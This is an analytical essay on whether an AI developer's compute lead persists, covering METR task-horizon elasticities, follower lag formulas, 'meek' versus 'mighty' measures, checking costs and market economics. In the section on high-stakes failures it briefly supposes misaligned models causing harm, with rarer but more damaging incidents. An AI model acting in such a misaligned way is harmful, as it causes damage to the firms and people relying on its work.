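The LessWrong post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* directly compares METR's horizons with estimates of training compute from Epoch AI, a research group. It fits one line to models from different companies and years, with a slope of 0.694 and an R-squared of 0.73. A second fit, to GPT models only, has a slope of 0.509 but uses just four points.

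The title includes "kind of" because the line also reflects better algorithms. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the line attributes the gains from both to compute. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B, for example, took about as much training compute as OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 but has a much longer horizon.

One can estimate how much this inflates the slope. Whitfill and colleagues calculate from their elasticity and METR's trend that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year. If training compute grew fivefold a year over the same period, an elasticity of 0.454 would produce a slope of about 0.8 across successive models. The post's slope of 0.694 is somewhat lower, but the two results are compatible given the scatter in the post's data.

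The table shows what each slope would mean for a developer that buys more compute.

| Horizon elasticity | Source of the estimate | Gain from 2 times the compute | Gain from 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.155 | Loss scaling law | 1.11 | 1.43 |
| 0.454 | Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 | 1.37 | 2.84 |
| 0.694 | Models of different ages | 1.62 | 4.94 |

Of the three figures, 0.454 is the best estimate of the effect of extra compute when algorithms stay the same. The lowest figure describes how well a model predicts average text, and the highest includes improvements that a rival may get without buying any compute. However, 0.454 comes from small and mid-sized models from 2024, plus one large one, and other developers' models may respond differently to extra compute.

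*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found another source of error, a kink in METR's scale. Tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so a model family whose horizon crosses this range will seem to have a high elasticity. GPT-4's four-minute horizon is within this range, so any slope that depends heavily on GPT-4 is subject to the same error.

### Converting a compute gap into a lag

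A follower's lag is the number of months it takes to reach a capability that the leader already has. If the leader has k times the compute and both use the same algorithms, its horizon is k^γ times as long. That is γ · log₂ k doublings, and if each doubling takes d months,

lag = d · γ · log₂ k

If task horizons double every four months and their elasticity to compute is 0.454, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be 1.5 doublings, or six months, behind. The lag would be two months at an elasticity of 0.155 and nine months at 0.694. With half the leader's compute, the follower would be less than two months behind at 0.454.

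The six-month figure combines an elasticity from models of 2024 with a doubling time from later years, and the combination has an odd implication. When the horizon depends only on effective compute, a follower reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown tenfold. A six-month lag therefore means that effective compute grows tenfold every six months, or about a hundredfold a year. If training compute supplies a factor of five, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 20, far more than the 3.5 that Whitfill and colleagues estimated for earlier years. (Their 95% interval is so wide, from 1.9 to 37, that it doesn't exclude 20.)

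Alternatively, algorithms may still improve 3.5-fold a year and the elasticity may have risen. Effective compute would then grow about 17-fold a year, a four-month doubling time would require an elasticity of about 0.73, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would lag by nearly ten months. A reasonable range for that lag is six to ten months, provided that the follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's and good algorithms spread to everyone at once.

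Under those conditions, the shape of the curve doesn't affect how long a follower takes to match a given system. Even if the horizon grew exponentially with compute, so that the leader's was 512 times as long as the follower's, a follower whose effective compute grew 17-fold a year would match the leader's present system in under ten months. The winner-take-all argument would still depend on customers paying a great deal for a lead of that length.

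The lag depends on whether algorithms spread between companies. If they don't, a follower has to discover everything with its own experiments. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute for both training and experiments then has worse algorithms as well as a smaller training run. With their value of 0.95 for λ/β, the combined exponent is 0.454 × 1.95, or about 0.89, so the company's horizon is nearly eight times shorter and it lags by about a year. Secrecy therefore roughly doubles the six-month lag without any change in spending. The lag is longer still if the follower's compute also grows more slowly than the leader's.

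### What reinforcement learning may change

All these slopes rely on models whose developers spent most of their training compute on predicting text. Since late 2024, developers have put much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress sped up at the same time. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures of capability, including the logarithm of METR's horizon, and checked how well each curve predicted the scores of later models left out of the fit.

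On three of the measures, including METR's, two straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI notes that the three measures that sped up lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

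This could mean a lasting rise in the elasticity, because reinforcement learning on long tasks directly reduces the mistakes that end them, while text prediction reduces those mistakes only as a by-product. But some of the gain could be temporary, because reinforcement learning started from a tiny share of compute. While the share is tiny, a company can increase it tenfold without adding much to its total bill. Once the share is large, another tenfold increase requires roughly ten times the total budget.

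In the discussion under *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, one commenter predicted that trends from before 2025 would be a poor guide to the new regime, whose slope would become clear only in 2026 and 2027. Another pointed out that the reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet already lay above a line through the older GPT models. A single figure for training compute doesn't show how a developer divided that compute between text prediction and reinforcement learning.

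Counting operations can also understate how much chip time training takes. During reinforcement learning, a model generates its attempts one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time moving data instead of calculating. A worked estimate in the same discussion puts their utilization at about 12% of capacity, compared with about 40% when training on text. A reinforcement learning run may therefore occupy as many chips for as long as a text-training run that uses more operations.

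Gundlach and colleagues explained diminishing returns by saying that models come ever closer to a fixed target, the text that people have written. They are unsure whether this argument still holds for models that learn from their own attempts, because those models have no such target and can acquire skills that no text describes.

Reasoning models also use more compute each time they run. Gundlach and colleagues adopt the hypothesis that training and inference compute can replace each other, so that a developer could halve one, double the other and get the same performance. A follower whose model was trained with less compute could then catch up by running it for longer. But Fogelson and colleagues report sharply diminishing returns on METR's horizon when a finished model simply gets more inference compute. The horizon is probably much less elastic to inference compute than to training compute,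 at least with the methods used so far.

### Will horizons grow faster than exponentially?

Some forecasters think the power law will not last. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) extends METR's trend using effective compute, and by default each doubling of the horizon becomes easier than the last. The main reason is that AI systems will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. Their horizon would then be infinite, and an exponential never reaches infinity, so the trend has to bend upwards. Users can choose an exponential or a slower curve instead, and many of the model's settings are intuitive guesses, according to the post that presents it.

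This is a weak argument for faster progress. Someone who trusts the exponential could accept every step and conclude that such systems are further away than people think. The infinite horizon also depends on how task length is defined. METR measures it only from successful human attempts. If a problem took the people who solved it ten years, most people who tried never solved it. An agent that solves half of such problems would have a horizon of ten years, even though it may be better than any living researcher.

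A better argument is that later doublings of the task horizon require fewer new skills. Going from one-minute tasks to one-hour tasks requires learning to plan, test and recover from mistakes, while a person who can run a project for a month needs to learn comparatively little to run one for ten months. If models pick up skills at a steady pace, the later doublings should come faster. But skills such as planning are matters of degree, and a level that is adequate for a month may fail over a year.

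METR's tasks don't yet show doublings becoming easier at long lengths. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the stretch of easier doublings ends at about 30 minutes, after which difficulty again rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Few tasks are longer than a day, so the data can't show what happens beyond that. The recent acceleration also isn't an artifact of the easier stretch. The frontier took 21 months to go from GPT-4's four minutes to o1's 40 minutes, mostly within that stretch, and then 14 months to go from 40 minutes to 12 hours, where doublings are harder.

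METR uses a 50% success rate for tasks of every length, but people also fail more often as tasks get longer. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore compares agents with the success rate of METR's human testers. By that measure, horizons have grown faster than METR's 50% trend, which doubled every 6.8 months over the same period, and they would reach the human level in roughly 2026 or 2027. METR gives these human results little weight because the testers had poor incentives to finish long tasks, and a low human success rate makes the agents look better. According to a defence of the analysis in *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a stronger human baseline only moves the date from early to late 2026. A critic quoted there expects the horizon to be "exponential until the last few doublings, not hyperbolic".

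An infinite horizon is less significant here than it seems, because an agent can reach one while improving steadily, without a jump in its success rate on any particular job. If success falls more slowly with task length for people than for agents, the two curves cross at some length, which is the agent's horizon relative to people. As the agent's curve rises, the crossing point moves to longer tasks and eventually disappears.

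Several of the accelerating curves that Epoch AI tried also performed well, so a single step up to a faster exponential and a continuous acceleration both remain possible. When METR combined its older estimates for early models with the new ones, the doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, the same as in its older data, and the trend line was slightly less straight. A single step up seems the simpler explanation, because the arrival of reasoning models is an obvious cause and the timing fits.

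If the doubling time does keep shrinking, the ratio between the leader's task horizon and that of a follower a fixed time behind will grow. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes a tenth less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into 40 months. A follower that stays six months behind has a horizon about a third as long as the leader's after six months, an eighth as long after two years, and less than one four-hundredth as long after three. Ord treats the end date in models like this as a sign that some factor they omit must become dominant before then. That factor might be a shortage of compute or a limit to what the measure can register, and the gap would stop widening once it took effect.

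## When a compute lead lasts and when it closes

A follower that always has a tenth of the leader's compute stays a fixed number of months behind. Most developers can't maintain even that ratio, because the biggest budgets have grown several-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues argued that the gap closes even in the extreme case where a developer spends the same sum every year while the leader's spending grows 3.6-fold a year.

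### A fixed budget against a growing one

In the paper's model, both developers start with a training budget of $1,000, which the paper gives as the price of a leading language model in 2017. Both benefit from cheaper hardware and better algorithms, so the developer with a fixed budget still increases its effective compute 3.9-fold a year, while the leader's grows 14-fold.

Under the loss scaling law, the gap in loss after t years is

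gap = A · [(g_h · g_a)^t · C₀]^(−α) − A · [(g_h · g_a · g_i)^t · C₀]^(−α)

C₀ is the compute that $1,000 buys at the start, about 10^20 operations. The yearly growth factors are g_h for hardware (1.4), g_a for algorithms (2.8) and g_i for the leader's spending (3.57). The scaling law's constants are A = 1070 and α = 0.155.

The gap starts at zero because both developers have the same compute. It widens while the leader collects the easy gains. Later the leader has little reducible loss left to remove, and the follower is collecting the gains that the leader has already had. The gap is widest at

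t = ln[ln(g_h · g_a · g_i) / ln(g_h · g_a)] / (α · ln g_i)

which comes to 3.3 years. With the older scaling law, whose exponent is much smaller, Gundlach and colleagues put the peak at about ten years.

| Years | Reducible loss, fixed budget | Reducible loss, leader | Gap | Leader's training budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | $1,000 |
| 3.3 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 | $67,000 |
| 10 | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 | $340 million |
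| 20 | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.012 | $110 trillion |

The last row is impossible, since the budget would be about as large as the world's yearly output. That doesn't weaken the argument much, because Gundlach and colleagues also modeled spending growth that slows or stops after five years, and the loss gap hardly changed.

A bigger problem is that they measure the gap by subtraction. By year 10 the follower's reducible loss is only 0.088 higher than the leader's, but it is seven times the leader's, and by year 20 it is about 50 times the leader's. If task horizon is inversely proportional to reducible loss, the leader's horizon is seven times as long as the follower's in year 10 and about 50 times as long in year 20. The same equations would then predict that the ratio between their task horizons grows even as the difference between their losses shrinks.

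Gundlach and colleagues did look for signs that the loss gap understates real differences. One test asks how many tokens of text an ideal observer would need to tell, with 95% confidence, which of two models predicts better. The answer is about 2.65 divided by the loss gap, which gives 13 tokens at the peak, 30 after ten years and about 220 after 20. The models do become harder to tell apart, though 220 tokens is still only a longish paragraph. (Real readers are far from ideal, and Gundlach and colleagues add a factor to allow for that.)

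They also converted loss into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The gap in scores opened and then closed, like the gap in loss. When a task required five right answers instead of one, the leader kept its advantage for longer. Their fitted curve tops out at about 80% accuracy per answer, so even a model at the top of the curve would get all five right only about a third of the time. The gap might therefore be larger for more accurate models.

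Someone who only wants to run a model rather than train one catches up much sooner. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a fixed budget per token pays for a model nine times larger every year. Training a model ten times larger takes about 100 times the compute, so the buyer can soon afford the best model available. In data from 2025, models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens were closing in on the best models. When the researchers compared models by size instead, the gap looked constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive.

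Besides the doubts about reinforcement learning, they name two cases in which a small loss gap may hide a large difference in ability. Arithmetic makes up a tiny share of text, so a model that can't add has almost the same average loss as one that can. And in a contest, an opponent will look for the situations that its rival handles worst.

### Which measures let the follower catch up

Fogelson and colleagues worked out in general which measures converge. They call a measure "meek" if the gap between the leader and the follower vanishes in the long run, and "mighty" if the gap persists. The terms come from the title of the earlier paper, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*.

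Let P(C) be a smooth measure of performance that never falls as effective compute C rises. It is meek if, for every pair of yearly growth factors b > a > 1 and every starting level C₀,

P(b^t · C₀) − P(a^t · C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

On any measure with a ceiling, the gap between the leader and the follower eventually closes, because both move along the same curve at different speeds and end up just below the ceiling.

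An unbounded measure is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute:

P(C) / log log C → 0 as C → ∞

(The proof requires P to grow in a regular way, without speeding up and slowing down forever.)

The double logarithm comes from the two exponential growth rates. After t years, the logarithm of the leader's compute is t · log b + log C₀, and the follower's is t · log a + log C₀. Their ratio approaches log b / log a as t grows. Taking the logarithm again turns this nearly constant ratio into a nearly constant difference. If a measure grows exactly like log log C, the follower's gap on that measure therefore approaches a fixed size.

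Very few measures grow more slowly than the double logarithm of compute, which rises by only 0.69 when compute goes from 10^20 to 10^40 operations. In practice, any measure that keeps rising noticeably with compute is mighty.

| Growth with compute C | Example | Gap in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Success rate on a fixed set of tasks | Vanishes |
| √(log log C) | None in common use | Vanishes |
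| log log C | None in common use | Settles at a constant |
| log C | Capability index | Widens by a fixed amount each year |
| C^γ | Task horizon | Widens exponentially |

Whether a compute lead in a single skill lasts can depend on how the skill is measured, even for the same agent on the same tasks. Success rate is "meek", meaning that a lead in it closes, because it can't exceed 100%. Reliability counted in "nines" (99%, 99.9%, 99.99%) has no ceiling and, under the loss scaling law, rises with the logarithm of compute, so it is "mighty" and a lead in it can last.

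The classification still holds if compute grows more slowly. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the same measures are meek even if compute grows only as a power of time, although convergence then takes longer. The classification also holds if algorithms help large training runs more than small ones, because that only gives the leader a higher growth rate. Export controls on chips therefore hold a country back permanently on mighty measures but only delay it on meek ones.

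### The two measures on METR's data

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with METR's horizons. They start both developers at GPT-4's level in March 2023 and let the leader follow the old trend, a doubling every seven months. The fixed-budget developer follows the same path more slowly. Its speed relative to the leader's is the ratio of the two growth rates in effective compute:

ρ = log(g_h · g_a) / log(g_h · g_a · g_i) = log(1.36 × 2.8) / log(1.36 × 2.8 × 3.0) ≈ 0.55

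So after ten years the fixed-budget developer is where the leader was after five and a half. To get success rates, Fogelson and colleagues use METR's curve with an 80% horizon that is one fifth of the 50% horizon. The results below come from running their published code. The row for a one-month task is added here, using the same constants and Kwa and colleagues' figure of 167 working hours in a month.

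| | After 3.5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's task horizon | 6.3 hours | 14,000 hours |
| Fixed-budget developer's task horizon | 58 minutes | 67 hours |
| Ratio of horizons | 6.5 | 212 |
| Lag | 1.6 years | 4.5 years |
| Success gap on one-hour tasks | 34 points | 3 points |
| Success gap on four-hour tasks | 37 points | 8 points |
| Success gap on one-month tasks | 4 points | 67 points |

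On one-hour tasks, the gap is near its peak after three and a half years and almost gone after ten. Between those two points, the ratio of horizons grows from 6.5 to 212. The gap on one-month tasks starts small because neither agent can do them. It peaks at about 74 points in the ninth year and falls to 12 points by the fifteenth. The leader's advantage on any particular task is temporary, but there is always some longer task on which it is large.

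The lag also keeps growing by more than five months every year, even while the gap in success on one-hour tasks is closing.

Fogelson and colleagues describe their results as stylized, and several of the inputs are already out of date. The model gives the leader a horizon of about three hours in February 2026, when METR measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If the horizon doubled every four months from the start, the ratio after three and a half years would be 27 instead of 6.5. The model also assumes that good algorithms reach everyone at once. However, its implied horizon elasticity of 0.49 is close to the 0.454 that Whitfill and colleagues estimated from models of different sizes.

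The example applies less well to the leader's serious rivals, because none of them has a fixed budget. If a rival doubles its spending every year while the leader triples its own, the rival's task horizon doubles 0.83 times as often as the leader's. Its horizon is then half as long as the leader's after three and a half years, and a seventh as long after ten. The ratio of the leader's horizon to the rival's grows only while the leader's spending grows faster, and it stays constant if both budgets grow at the same rate.

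The leader also can't triple its spending every year forever. At that rate, if GPT-4's training run cost $50 million, a run ten years later would cost about $3 trillion. Fogelson and colleagues point out that revenue has to keep up with this spending, or the compute gap may shrink. Whether the horizon gap keeps widening therefore depends on how much buyers will pay for longer horizons.

### The buyer who checks and the buyer who delegates

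Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use coding agents. One reviews the code each time the agent completes a few hours' worth of human work, and wants as few mistakes as possible in each batch. The other wants to hand over the longest task the agent can complete at a tolerable failure rate.

In the example from METR's data, the two engineers would see different gaps between the developers in 2033. If the checking engineer reviews the work in four-hour batches, the leader's agent gets 99.9% of them right and the fixed-budget developer's agent gets 92%. A month's work is 42 batches, so the fixed-budget developer's agent would have to redo three or four. If the delegating engineer hands over the whole month's work at once, the leader's agent succeeds 98% of the time and the other agent 31%.

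But the engineer who delegates long tasks can instead split the work into pieces and check each one. A long horizon is worth at most what this splitting and checking would cost him, which isn't much on many jobs.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues model this choice in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026). A firm divides a job into steps and gives a chain of consecutive steps to AI, and a person checks only the chain's final output. In their example, an AI analyses data and then drafts a report. Checking the report takes the same effort whether the AI did both steps or only the drafting. A longer chain reduces the number of checks but is less likely to succeed as a whole.

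A simplified calculation shows what this is worth. Suppose that each check takes a person v hours, always reveals a failure, and sends a failed chain back for a fresh attempt. As in Ord's half-life model, and in *Agent economics* (2026), a post that applies the same exponential decay to the costs of agents, success halves with each additional horizon T. A chain of n hours then takes 2^(n/T) attempts on average, and the checking time per hour of finished work is

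v · 2^(n/T) / n

This is lowest when n is 1.44 times T, where it is about 1.9 · v / T. The table assumes each check takes half an hour.

| Task horizon | Checking per 100 hours of finished work |
|---|---|
| 4 hours | 24 hours |
| 16 hours | 6 hours |
| 64 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 256 hours | 0.4 hours |

Each doubling of the horizon saves this firm half as much checking as the doubling before it. The horizon can grow without limit, but its value to the firm is capped because no agent can save more than all of the checking. By the first theorem of Fogelson and colleagues, a developer with a fixed budget therefore eventually catches up on that value. If the leader's horizon is 160 hours and a rival's is 16, the leader's agent saves the firm about five more hours of checking per 100 hours of work than the rival's does. The leader can charge extra for that, but the premium shrinks as the rival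 improves.

The calculation leaves out the cost of failed attempts and the delay they cause. It also treats a second attempt as independent of the first, although METR's data suggest that an agent often fails the same task repeatedly. Both simplifications favour the leader. So does the assumption that every check takes the same time, because checking a month's output surely takes longer than checking an afternoon's. If checking time grew in proportion to the length of the chain, a longer chain would save no checking time.

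*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expects checking agents' work to become the main bottleneck as tasks lengthen, because feedback on a long task arrives late and few people have the expertise to judge the work. It also predicts that firms will deploy unchecked work, because running agents keeps getting cheaper and checking doesn't. A firm that has stopped checking relies entirely on the agent, so it would have much more reason than a careful firm to buy from the leader.

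Demand may also jump. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a small change in ability can abruptly move a user from doing the work to delegating it with checks, and then to delegating it without checks. Demirer and colleagues find similar thresholds: a better agent changes little until it crosses one, and then the firm rearranges the whole job around longer chains. The developer whose agent crosses such a threshold first could win many customers at once and keep them to itself until a rival's agent crossed it too.

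### Splitting a long task into pieces

A follower can also do some of the splitting for its customers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes an extreme case, a system called MAKER that divides a task into single steps, corrects errors at every step, and discards answers whose form suggests that something went wrong.

Errors in small steps are easy to catch, even though a task with a million steps offers a million chances to make one. For example, if an agent gets a step wrong 1% of the time, several copies of it can attempt each step independently, and taking the majority answer will remove most of the errors.

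| Copies per step | Step error rate | 50% task horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 69 steps |
| 3 | 0.03% | 2,300 steps |
| 5 | 0.001% | 70,000 steps |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 2 million steps |

Here the horizon grows exponentially with compute, since each additional pair of copies multiplies it by about 30. A follower could use this as easily as the leader. On such a task, a developer that spent seven times as much running a mediocre model would beat a single copy of a far better one.

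Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes rather than independent ones, and a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the copies share. The method also requires someone to know the steps in advance and to recognize when two answers agree. Both are easy for a puzzle with fixed rules and much harder for a legal brief.

*Maestro Order* (2026), which describes software for coordinating several models, treats splitting a task as the riskiest operation, because it can only reduce reliability unless something verifies the result at each boundary between parts. The software splits a task only when it can check each part and the parts are independent or have a clear order. When nobody can know the right division beforehand, it solves one part, looks at the result and revises the rest of the plan.

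Splitting tasks into subtasks can give mixed results on ordinary work. *SheetMind* (2025) tested several versions of an agent built on the small model GPT-5-mini on 221 spreadsheet tasks. The version that did best overall did not split tasks, and on 35% of them it returned a plausible file with wrong contents. Adding a manager that split the tasks cut this to 24%, but 39% of the subtasks in the full system never finished. Splitting replaced some hidden failures with visible ones, which is useful in work like accounting, but it did not make the agent better at spreadsheets.

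In everyday use, people do much of the splitting of tasks themselves. Anthropic (2026) estimated success rates from about a million conversations on its consumer site and a million business requests through its API, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had put that model's 50% task horizon at about two hours. Anthropic's data gave a horizon of about 3.5 hours for the business requests and about 19 hours for the consumer conversations.

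Anthropic attributes the difference partly to users breaking tasks into steps and correcting the model as it goes, and partly to users bringing only tasks they expect to work. Claude judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed, so the numbers are rough. Still, 19 hours is more than nine times METR's figure. At an elasticity of 0.454, a developer would need over 100 times the compute to lengthen an unaided agent's horizon that much. Even if task choice explains most of the difference, an attentive user can probably make up for a good part of a follower's disadvantage.

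### Do longer tasks bring in more money?

When the best horizons had reached about an hour, Ho (2025) asked in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* why agents that could supposedly do hour-long tasks had not produced economic value to match. Evidence from 2026 suggests that customers' tasks become more valuable as agents improve, but that their value grows much more slowly than horizons do.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It estimated that the average cost of having a session's work done on a freelance marketplace rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. Over a similar period, from August to February, the best horizon on METR's chart rose from 3 hours to 12.

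The value of a session rose by 27% when the horizon quadrupled, which corresponds to an elasticity of value with respect to horizon of about 0.17. The elasticity of horizon with respect to compute is 0.454, so ten times the compute would make a session about 20% more valuable.

By the theorems, even that would be a mighty measure, because a power law with a small exponent still has no ceiling. The gap would persist forever, but it might never be worth what the compute that created it cost. If the estimate is anywhere near right, that is a serious weakness in the winner-take-all argument. But the estimate is rough, because Anthropic trusts its prices only for comparing tasks with each other, many sessions didn't use the newest model, and the value of a session leaves out how many more sessions people started. The data also exclude agents that run without a person present, which probably do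 the longest tasks.

The people in these sessions stay closely involved. A typical session has about four exchanges, each prompt leads to around ten actions, and users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do. In separate data on Claude Code, Anthropic found that the median stretch of work between a user's messages lasted about 45 seconds and had barely changed for months. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, so a small group of users is learning to delegate more. A minute of the agent's time can correspond to many more minutes of human work, but most customers still check what the agent does.

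Task length also predicts price poorly. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, collected 100 tasks from office workers in China. The average task took 2.3 hours and had a market price of $6.86, about $3 an hour. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) gathered 240 projects from freelance professionals. The longest took more than 100 hours, and the most expensive cost more than $10,000. An agent that can do two hours of expert design work may therefore earn more than one that can do a week of routine formatting.

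Zhou and colleagues also weighted each model's score by the price of the tasks, and found that the model with the highest average score did not necessarily capture the most value. A follower that is good at the expensive tasks could therefore out-earn a leader that is slightly better on average. They tested five models, all from Chinese developers. The best scored 17.9, against 27.8 for people, so none was close to taking the whole market.

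The price buyers will pay also depends on how much a failure would cost them. *State of AI* (2026) examined 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. Businesses with critical tasks paid high prices, while hobbyists and routine software moved to cheap models. Usage responded only weakly to price, so the paper concludes that language models are not yet interchangeable. When a few dollars' worth of AI saves an hour of a programmer's time, even a slightly better model justifies a much higher price.

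When the stakes are high, a small gap in failure rates can still cost a lot of money. On a task where failure costs $1 million, the roughly three-point gap that remains on one-hour tasks after ten years is worth about $26,000 per task. Fogelson and colleagues make a similar point about harm from misaligned models, where incidents may become less frequent while each one does more damage. In their METR example, the fixed-budget developer's failure rate on one-hour tasks eventually falls by about 43% a year. The expected loss from choosing the cheaper agent would still grow if the stakes rose by more than 75% a year. The stakes don't rise for a firm that pays the same agent to process the same invoices every year.

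### How much long work there is

A longer horizon is worth more only if there is work that needs it. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) assumes that each buyer has a minimum quality and pays nothing for a model below it. Better models attract buyers with higher minimums, and its analysis allows for diminishing returns as quality rises. A buyer whose minimum is a two-hour horizon gains nothing from a two-month one, and can choose the cheapest developer that meets the minimum.

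*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) compares economies in which task complexity has an upper limit with economies in which it has none. AI eventually automates everything that people can do if there is a limit, but otherwise some tasks always remain out of reach. In the case without a limit, task complexity follows a Pareto distribution, so the share of tasks more complex than h falls as h^(−λ).

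Applying this to task length gives a test of whether the leader's advantage lasts. Suppose that value is proportional to hours of work, the shortest task takes one hour, and the total number of tasks is fixed. If λ is above 1, the total hours of work across all tasks are finite. With λ equal to 2, tasks longer than 16 hours make up a sixteenth of all the work. An agent with a long enough horizon therefore covers nearly all of the work, and a follower later does too. If λ is 1 or less, the total is infinite, and each increase in the horizon opens up enough new work to keep the leader's gap from closing.

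Nobody can infer λ from today's job market, because people already divide long projects into assignments that a manager can supervise. An architecture firm may spend three years on a hospital, but few of its staff go a month without someone reviewing their drawings. Agents that never needed supervision might make other ways of working worthwhile, and very long tasks that nobody attempts today could turn out to be valuable. Research is the most plausible example, since the useful steps are often unknown until someone has taken them. λ might therefore be low, which would favor the leader, but there is little evidence for this so far.

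### When a small edge takes the prize

In some markets, buyers care only about being better than someone else. A trader profits by noticing a mispriced share before others do. A litigant wants a better lawyer than the other side's. A security team has to find flaws in its company's software before attackers do. Fogelson and colleagues set such cases apart because the reward depends on two developers' abilities, while their theorems cover measures of one developer's ability.

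Games show how much this changes. In the Bradley-Terry model, which underlies the Elo ratings used in chess, a player with strength γ₁ beats a player with strength γ₂ with probability

γ₁ / (γ₁ + γ₂)

Studies of several board games find that strength follows a power law in training compute. Both the leader and the follower eventually win nearly every game against a fixed opponent, such as the human world champion. An ordinary phone can now beat any grandmaster at chess. But the follower does worse and worse against the leader, because the ratio of the leader's strength to the follower's keeps growing.

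If strength in some contest grew in proportion to the task horizon, the leader in the METR example would beat the fixed-budget developer 87% of the time after three and a half years and 99.5% of the time after ten. By then, the two agents' success rates on one-hour tasks would differ by only three percentage points.

A head start can matter in the same way. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models AI companies competing for a commercial prize. With two companies, the one that arrives m months earlier wins with probability

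1 / (1 + e^(−κ · m))

where κ measures how much the prize depends on arriving early. If κ is 0, the prize is a lottery and speed is worthless. A six-month lead wins 65% of the time when κ is 0.1 per month and 95% of the time when it is 0.5. In the second kind of market, the six-month lag of a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be nearly as bad as having no product.

The advantage from more compute has limits. A game may have a best strategy that nobody has found, and as players approach perfect play, additional compute adds fewer wins. A lawsuit has only so many facts and precedents, so beyond some point a better agent may find nothing that the other side's agent missed. The more a verdict depends on the luck of which judge hears the case, the less a litigant should pay for a slightly better brief. In security, an attack that requires only a fixed level of skill becomes available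 to everyone once cheap models reach that level, but relative skill still matters when an attacker has to adapt to a live defender.

A developer can also rent the same agent to both sides of a lawsuit, or to every trading firm. The customers' advantages then cancel out, but they all keep paying because none dares to use a worse one. This could be very profitable for the leader, since the price would depend on what customers stand to lose and not on how much better the work is. The total they spend is still limited by the size of the prizes, and it is unclear what share of AI spending goes to contests like these.

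The leading firm is also least secure in markets where revenue depends on rank. Fogelson and colleagues note that a small increase in compute can be enough for one developer to overtake another. When two companies have similar budgets, each new model may change which one leads, and customers who paid for the best agent have a strong reason to switch to the new one. Nearly all the market's revenue can therefore go to one developer this year and a different one the next.

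## What the best system costs, and how many firms can carry that cost

A developer that loses the top position has to cover its costs until it can regain that position. Training a model and the research behind it are fixed costs, which the developer pays once no matter how many customers it finds. Running the model is a variable cost, which the developer pays for every task.

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing power that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Such estimates usually cover only the final training run, not the experiments before it. Full costs in 2025 ran to billions of dollars. Press reports collected by Epoch AI suggest that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers that year, with revenue of $4.5 billion. For the same year, Sevilla, Petrovic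 and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, put OpenAI's spending on research and development at $15 billion. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's compute spending is rising fourfold a year.

Whether a developer can afford a fixed cost of this size depends on how long the model brings in money. OpenAI's products brought in about $6 billion between August 2025, when it released GPT-5, and December, when GPT-5.2 replaced it. Running them cost about $4 billion, and salaries, marketing and administration used up nearly all the rest. In the four months before the release, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development. Its products made about $500 million a month after running costs, so at that rate it would have needed about ten months to earn back the $5 billion.

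Sevilla and colleagues attribute the short life to competition, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months. They also acknowledge that research can't be assigned exactly to individual models. Still, a developer that wants to stay at the frontier pays the "one-off" cost of training several times a year, so in practice it is closer to a recurring cost.

### Train once, run many copies

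A developer can run as many copies of a finished model as its chips allow, so a larger developer spreads the training cost over more work. Epoch AI derived the size of this advantage from two assumptions. Running twice as many copies produces twice the output. And a developer that multiplies its training compute by x can do the same work with x^c times less inference compute. Together, these imply

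output ∝ I · T^c

where I is inference compute and T is training compute. Epoch AI's earlier research suggests that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. In its example, a developer spends 10^26 operations on training and as many on running the model. If it doubles only the second figure, its output doubles. If it doubles both, its output quadruples, although its total compute has only doubled.

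Under the formula, if two rivals each get half of a given stock of chips, each produces a quarter of what a single developer could have produced with all of them. Together they produce half as much, because each has to use chips to train its own model. Ten equal rivals would together produce a tenth as much.

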